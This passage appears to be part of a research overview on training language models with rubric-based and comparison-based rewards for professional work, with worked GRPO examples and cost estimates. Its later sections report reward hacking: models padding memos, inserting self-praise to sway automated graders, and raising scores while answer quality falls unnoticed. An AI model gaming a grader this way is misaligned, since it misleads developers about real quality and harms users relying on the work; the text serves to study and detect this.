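Automated graders also need regular checks. For MKA, Singh and colleagues had three experts each mark one deliverable for each of 50 tasks. They don't report the cost, but if each of the 150 markings took 109 minutes at $81 an hour, the total would be about $22,000, as much as having Gemini 2.5 Pro mark about 40 models on APEX. The benchmark maker should repeat the check after changing the grader, and probably also when much stronger models arrive, because the grader may miss the kinds of mistakes they make.

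## Using the grade as a training reward

Reinforcement learning needs far more grades than a benchmark because every attempt at every training task needs a numerical score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model answered each training question 16 times. One pass through the paper's set of about 20,000 medical questions would produce 320,000 answers. If experts spent 109 minutes on each answer, as GDPval's graders did on a first comparison, they would need about 580,000 hours.

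Only an automated grader can handle that volume. The medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, which makes about 2.4 million marks. At ProfBench's prices, these would cost roughly $27,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a little over $300 with GPT-OSS-120B.

Grades used as a training reward have to distinguish between attempts at the same task, but they don't have to be accurate in absolute terms. A grader that scored every memo for the widower ten points too high would do no harm, because training depends only on how the memos score relative to each other.

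### Four memos for the widower

Suppose a model writes four memos on the widower's case, and they score 0.45, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.83 on the rubric. The average is 0.65. The training program subtracts it from each score, and the result determines how strongly it encourages or discourages each memo. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which here is 0.14:

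| Memo | Rubric score | Minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −1.42 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.72 | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | +0.18 | +1.27 |

Most of the studies below use this method, which is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small difference in scores. If three memos scored 0.70 and the fourth 0.74, the fourth would get +1.73, more than the best memo in the table. One wrong mark on a minor criterion could produce that gap.

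If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. The all-criteria pass rate therefore doesn't work as a reward for hard tasks, since all four memos would fail and get zero. The share of points earned is much better because it also distinguishes between memos that fail.

Raising negative scores to zero has a similar drawback. The reward in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) includes penalties but never falls below zero. A memo that earns no points and gives a dangerously wrong deadline would therefore get the same reward as a blank page.

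### Comparing the four memos

If each memo earns 1 for beating the human lawyer's memo and 0 for losing to it, a group of four provides no training signal when all four win or all four lose. If the results were independent, a model that wins 12.5% of its comparisons, as GPT-4o did on GDPval, would lose all four about 59% of the time, and a model that wins 85% would win all four about 52% of the time. Real attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so groups without a signal would be even more common.

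The grader can instead compare the four memos in pairs, which takes six verdicts. If the verdicts are consistent, the memos win three, two, one and zero comparisons, from best to worst. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and subtracting the average of 0.5 gives +0.50, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.50. These numbers would be the same whether the memos were almost identical or very different in quality, because the six verdicts give only a ranking.

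The number of verdicts also grows quickly with the number of attempts. Sixteen attempts form 120 pairs, or 240 readings if the grader sees each pair in both orders. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses this full set of comparisons as one of its baselines. *ArenaRL* (2026) identifies the computation required as a central bottleneck and replaces the full set with a knockout tournament, seeded to keep the strongest attempts apart at first. After seeding, a knockout among 16 attempts needs only 15 matches, but it ranks the early losers less precisely. *ArenaRL* argues for comparison because scoring each attempt separately gives unstable rewards, and it reports substantial gains over strong baselines in travel planning, research reports and writing.

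Rubrics normally have the advantage of measuring work against a fixed standard, but they lose it when training subtracts the group's average from each score. If all four memos give the widower the wrong deadline, training still encourages the best of them, whether the grades come from a rubric or from expert comparison.

### Learning from stored verdicts

A third route uses expert comparisons without asking experts to judge every attempt. Researchers collect pairs of deliverables with the experts' verdicts and train a separate model, called a *reward model*, to score each deliverable. They adjust it until the difference between two scores predicts which deliverable the experts preferred, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula that turns verdicts into ratings. The reward model can then score any number of new attempts.

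Collecting enough verdicts is the hard part. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding 5,000 responses from other models didn't help such a reward model guide training, and notes that other researchers succeeded with up to 20 million samples. At $86 per expert comparison, 5,000 verdicts would cost $430,000 and 20 million would cost $1.7 billion.

A reward model also learns any feature that correlates with the experts' preferences. Gunjal and colleagues list length, formatting quirks and graders' biases among the superficial features that such models tend to pick up. In Yang and colleagues' study of legal work, length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the "excellent" deliverables. A model trained with a reward model based on those verdicts would probably learn to write long memos.

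Stored verdicts can also improve rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. The model gets a reward when its rubric gives the preferred report the higher score. Rubrics from models without this training only weakly separated the preferred reports from the rejected ones. The trained model writes a list of criteria that an expert can read and correct, which is much harder to do with a reward model's single number.

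### A sum of points or one overall judgement

Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In the *explicit* version, a grader marks each criterion and a program adds up the weights. In the *implicit* version, the grader sees the whole rubric but gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used GPT-4o mini as the grader.

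The implicit version gave the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed sums are easier to interpret but may be brittle. A grader that sees the whole memo may detect when two correct statements lead to a wrong deadline, as in memo B. But the rating may also reflect the grader's own biases, which adding up separate marks is supposed to prevent.

They then trained models on 3,500 requests from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, and tested them on 1,000 others:

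| What the grader saw when it gave the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer too | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric that wasn't based on a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from a good answer worked about as well as human-written ones. For the widower's case, this suggests that a lawyer could write one correct memo and let a model turn it into criteria. If the memo had the wrong deadline, the criteria would probably repeat the error.

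The details of the rubric mattered little. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at guessing which mistakes to warn against. Using only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%, so including a wider range of criteria seems to help.

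GPT-4o mini gave the training rewards and also graded the main tests, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that this particular grader scores highly. A multiple-choice science test gives more independent evidence because it is scored against an answer key. On that test, the implicit version beat training with a rubric-free rating by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

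One of their published science rubrics also shows how a bad criterion can enter the training data. The rubric is for a question about how "immulcifiers" (presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. A model wrote the rubric and classed an explanation of immulcifiers as important, so a response that treats the word as a real term gets a higher reward than one that points out the mistake.

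### Adding criteria during training

A rubric's author can't foresee everything a model will produce in thousands of attempts, so Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training. For each request, they take eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. They use OpenAI's o3-mini to find differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turn them into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria.

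In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant fact about acids. Both get full marks until a criterion is added that distinguishes them.

New criteria can change which attempts training encourages. Suppose the widower's rubric is worth 100 points, and a comparison adds a 20-point criterion that only memos 2 and 3 meet. The scores become 0.38, 0.67, 0.77 and 0.69, averaging 0.63. Memo 2 now scores 0.04 above the average instead of 0.05 below it, and memo 3 overtakes memo 4. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the direction of training has an upper limit that rises with the total weight of the missing criteria.

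They trained a small Qwen model on 1,500 general requests and, in a separate experiment, on 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. People had written the original rubrics for both. The table gives results for the general requests on AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a language model picks the better of two answers:

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---:|---:|
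| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Rating without a rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing responses produced more useful criteria than examining them one at a time. But all the gains are much smaller in the last column, which adjusts the win rate for answer length. Human-written rubrics raised the unadjusted win rate by 16 points but did not raise the adjusted rate, so their gain on this test may have come entirely from longer answers. The new criteria raised the unadjusted rate by about 25 points and the adjusted rate by two or three.

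On the expert questions, the rubric score rose from 33.6% to 39.2% with human-written rubrics and to 41.5% with the added criteria. Accuracy on a difficult science test rose from 34.7% to 36.2% and 38.1%, respectively. These gains are modest, but padding can't explain the higher accuracy on the science test because it is graded against an answer key.

### Telling excellent work from good work

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward has to be most accurate about the best attempts. In the standard theory, training balances a high reward against staying close to the original model. The ideal result is:

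new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly the training program discourages change. If β is 0.1 and the four memos were equally likely at first, their probabilities change as follows:

| Memo's score | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.45 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 25% | 7% |
| 0.72 | 25% | 23% |
| 0.83 | 25% | 69% |

It hardly matters if the grader swaps the scores of the two worst memos, since the worst ends up at 7% instead of 2%, but if it swaps the two best, the best ends up at 23% instead of 69%. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a grader that ranked only the top tenth of responses correctly could still produce nearly ideal results, whereas errors at the top made performance collapse as training continued.

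Rubrics are weakest at telling strong answers apart. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the requests alone, and the researchers checked how often rubric scores matched the model's own direct preferences. They matched 66.2% of the time for pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% for pairs of stronger ones, partly because ties counted as mismatches. Two excellent memos may both meet every criterion and so receive the same score.

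The remedy was to show GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers from a pool generated by strong models, ask how they differed, and add the difference to the rubric. In a medical example, two good answers tied until the rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After several rounds, agreement on the stronger answers rose to 48–49%.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train a small model on 1,147 finance requests. They tested it on PRBench's finance questions, where its opponent was Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

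| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | PRBench score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Written from the request alone | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 39.1% | 26.9% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 42.2% | 28.4% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent, varied answers | 49.6% | 30.2% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The researchers did this so that a difference in taste between two models wouldn't confuse the results, but it means the win rate measures how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The PRBench scores are better evidence for finance work because professionals wrote those criteria. From the first rubrics to the last, the PRBench scores rise by only about three points, while the win rate rises by twelve.

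In longer runs, models trained with the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early, and then their win rates and PRBench scores fell quickly. The other refined rubrics only delayed the decline until late in training.

### WorkFactory's agents had no reward

Zeng and colleagues used WorkFactory to raise a model's score on the GDPval-AA scale from 879 to 1565, which is among the largest gains from training on office tasks. They had a stronger model, GLM-5.3, do each task and trained smaller models to reproduce its steps, without using reinforcement learning.

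Comparison played a small part in choosing the examples. For the 5% of tasks on which GLM-5.3 had taken the most steps, an automated judge compared its deliverable with one from a DeepSeek model. GLM-5.3 had up to four attempts to win, and the researchers dropped the task if it never won. The other 95% of examples only had to pass simple checks, such as whether a deliverable existed and had enough content.

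Zeng and colleagues' best model reached 1612, 34 points below GLM-5.3. Most of the benefit came early. For the model that rose to 1565, the first 5,000 tasks added 447 points and the last 35,000 added only 13. The choice of teacher mattered more than thousands of extra tasks. After training on the same 30,000 tasks, a model that copied GLM-5.3 reached 1483, and one that copied a weaker DeepSeek model reached 1248.

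Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the trained models' work in unlabelled pairs without a rubric. Since it had given no rewards during training, the models could not have learned to exploit its particular weaknesses, although they may have picked up a style from GLM-5.3 that automated judges rate highly. On GDPval's tasks, both models trained on the 30,000 examples scored well below their teachers. Reinforcement learning could in principle take a model past its teacher, because it can reward an attempt that is better than any example. Zeng and colleagues leave that for future work.

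### Blinded experts are missing

Other researchers have started to use rubric rewards for office files. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) first trains a small Qwen model on 3,000 examples, then uses rubric rewards on another 1,000 tasks. The grader, Qwen3.6-Plus, is given the deliverable, the reference files and the rubric. It does not use tools to open and examine the files, which would be more thorough but too slow for training. This is worrying for spreadsheets, because a model could learn to produce correct-looking numbers from faulty calculations.

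*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* then tests its trained models on the 220 public GDPval tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini applied the rubrics during training and also graded the GDPval deliverables. A higher score could therefore mean that the models produce better work or that they have learned what GPT-5.4 Mini accepts.

No published study from 2026 appears to have used either kind of grade to train a model on professional deliverables and then had blinded experts compare its work from before and after training. Such a study would need few new methods, since GDPval's graders already make blinded comparisons.

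The closest evidence comes from research tasks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans that a model wrote before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70.0% of the time (±5.3 points) and judged that those plans met 79.8% of the rubric items, up from 73.8% before training. At least for these plans, a gain of only six points on the rubric went with a clear preference among experts.

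### What models learn to exploit

During training, a model produces many small variations, and any variation that raises the reward becomes more common, whether or not it improves the work. When the reward rises without the work improving, researchers call it *reward hacking*. This can happen without any intent on the model's part.

Padding is the simplest case with rubrics. Since extra text rarely loses points, training will favour memos that include every statement that might be on the list. A memo could give the widower one deadline for serving notice, the end of 2026, and a page later give another, the end of 2028. It would meet both a correct criterion and the faulty criterion 21, but he wouldn't know which deadline to follow.

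Training on rubric grades doesn't always lead to padded answers. *Autorubric* (2026) used expert-written rubrics to train a small model to follow detailed instructions. On 81 test requests, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became 33% shorter. The paper used the same requests to choose the best version of the model, which may have inflated the score slightly. But the drop in length is too large to dismiss, and could be due to criteria that penalize extra material.

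Rezaei and colleagues describe earlier work in which models learned to praise their own responses with claims such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the grader to rate the advice as relevant. More generally, text inside a deliverable can sway an automated grader, and Nagl finds that no automated rubric grader is yet robust to manipulation.

When comparisons supply the reward, training is more likely to target polish. Clean layout, confident summaries and extra length can all win a close comparison, and each win makes them more common. This becomes a problem when polish is easier to improve than the analysis. If a judge notices headings but misses wrong deadlines, training will improve the headings without correcting the deadlines.

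### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the damage in medical consultations. After training with a sum of rubric points, the model's coverage (how much of the required content it included) rose by five points, but its appropriateness score fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. The fall appeared only on criteria the researchers had kept out of training, so a developer watching the reward would have seen steady improvement.

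The researchers also had two AI models judge pairs of answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all of them. The damage was therefore not just an artifact of the held-out criteria.

*RubricArmor* (2026) cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which similarly found that models learned to meet the wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell.

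Language models judged the medical consultations, using criteria some of which came from physicians. Nobody seems to have shown with blinded experts that the quality of professional deliverables fell as the reward rose. The medical results make this a serious possibility, and it could happen unnoticed because there are no expert checks.

### Detecting and reducing the problem

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for reward hacking by having two graders score the model every 20 training steps on tasks unlike those in training. One grader also provides the training rewards, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. If the gap between their scores grows, the model is probably learning to exploit the first grader's weaknesses. A constant gap doesn't affect this check, because a grader that is always five points too generous still shows the same trend.

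The method also counts the criteria that the training grader passes and the stronger one rejects. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, such disagreements rose from about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training to nearly half afterwards. However, a second grader can miss the same errors as the first. A judge from the same family as the training grader also preferred the untrained model, but by a smaller margin.

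*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. The rubric therefore varies between steps, so a trick that works on one criterion raises the reward less reliably. But random omission doesn't correct a wrong criterion. If criterion 21 applied in half the steps, training would still favour the wrong deadline in those steps.

*RubricArmor* instead repairs the rubrics before training begins, and its review of earlier work describes the two remedies as complementary. It also lists combining several reward models as a common precaution, so that an attempt can't get an undeserved high score by exploiting the errors of just one. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and the three graders on the first APEX panel mostly made the same ones.

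Experts could also compare the model's work from before and after training, without knowing which is which and without using the rubric. One comparison on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks would cost about $19,000 and be precise enough to detect a collapse like the one in the medical consultations.
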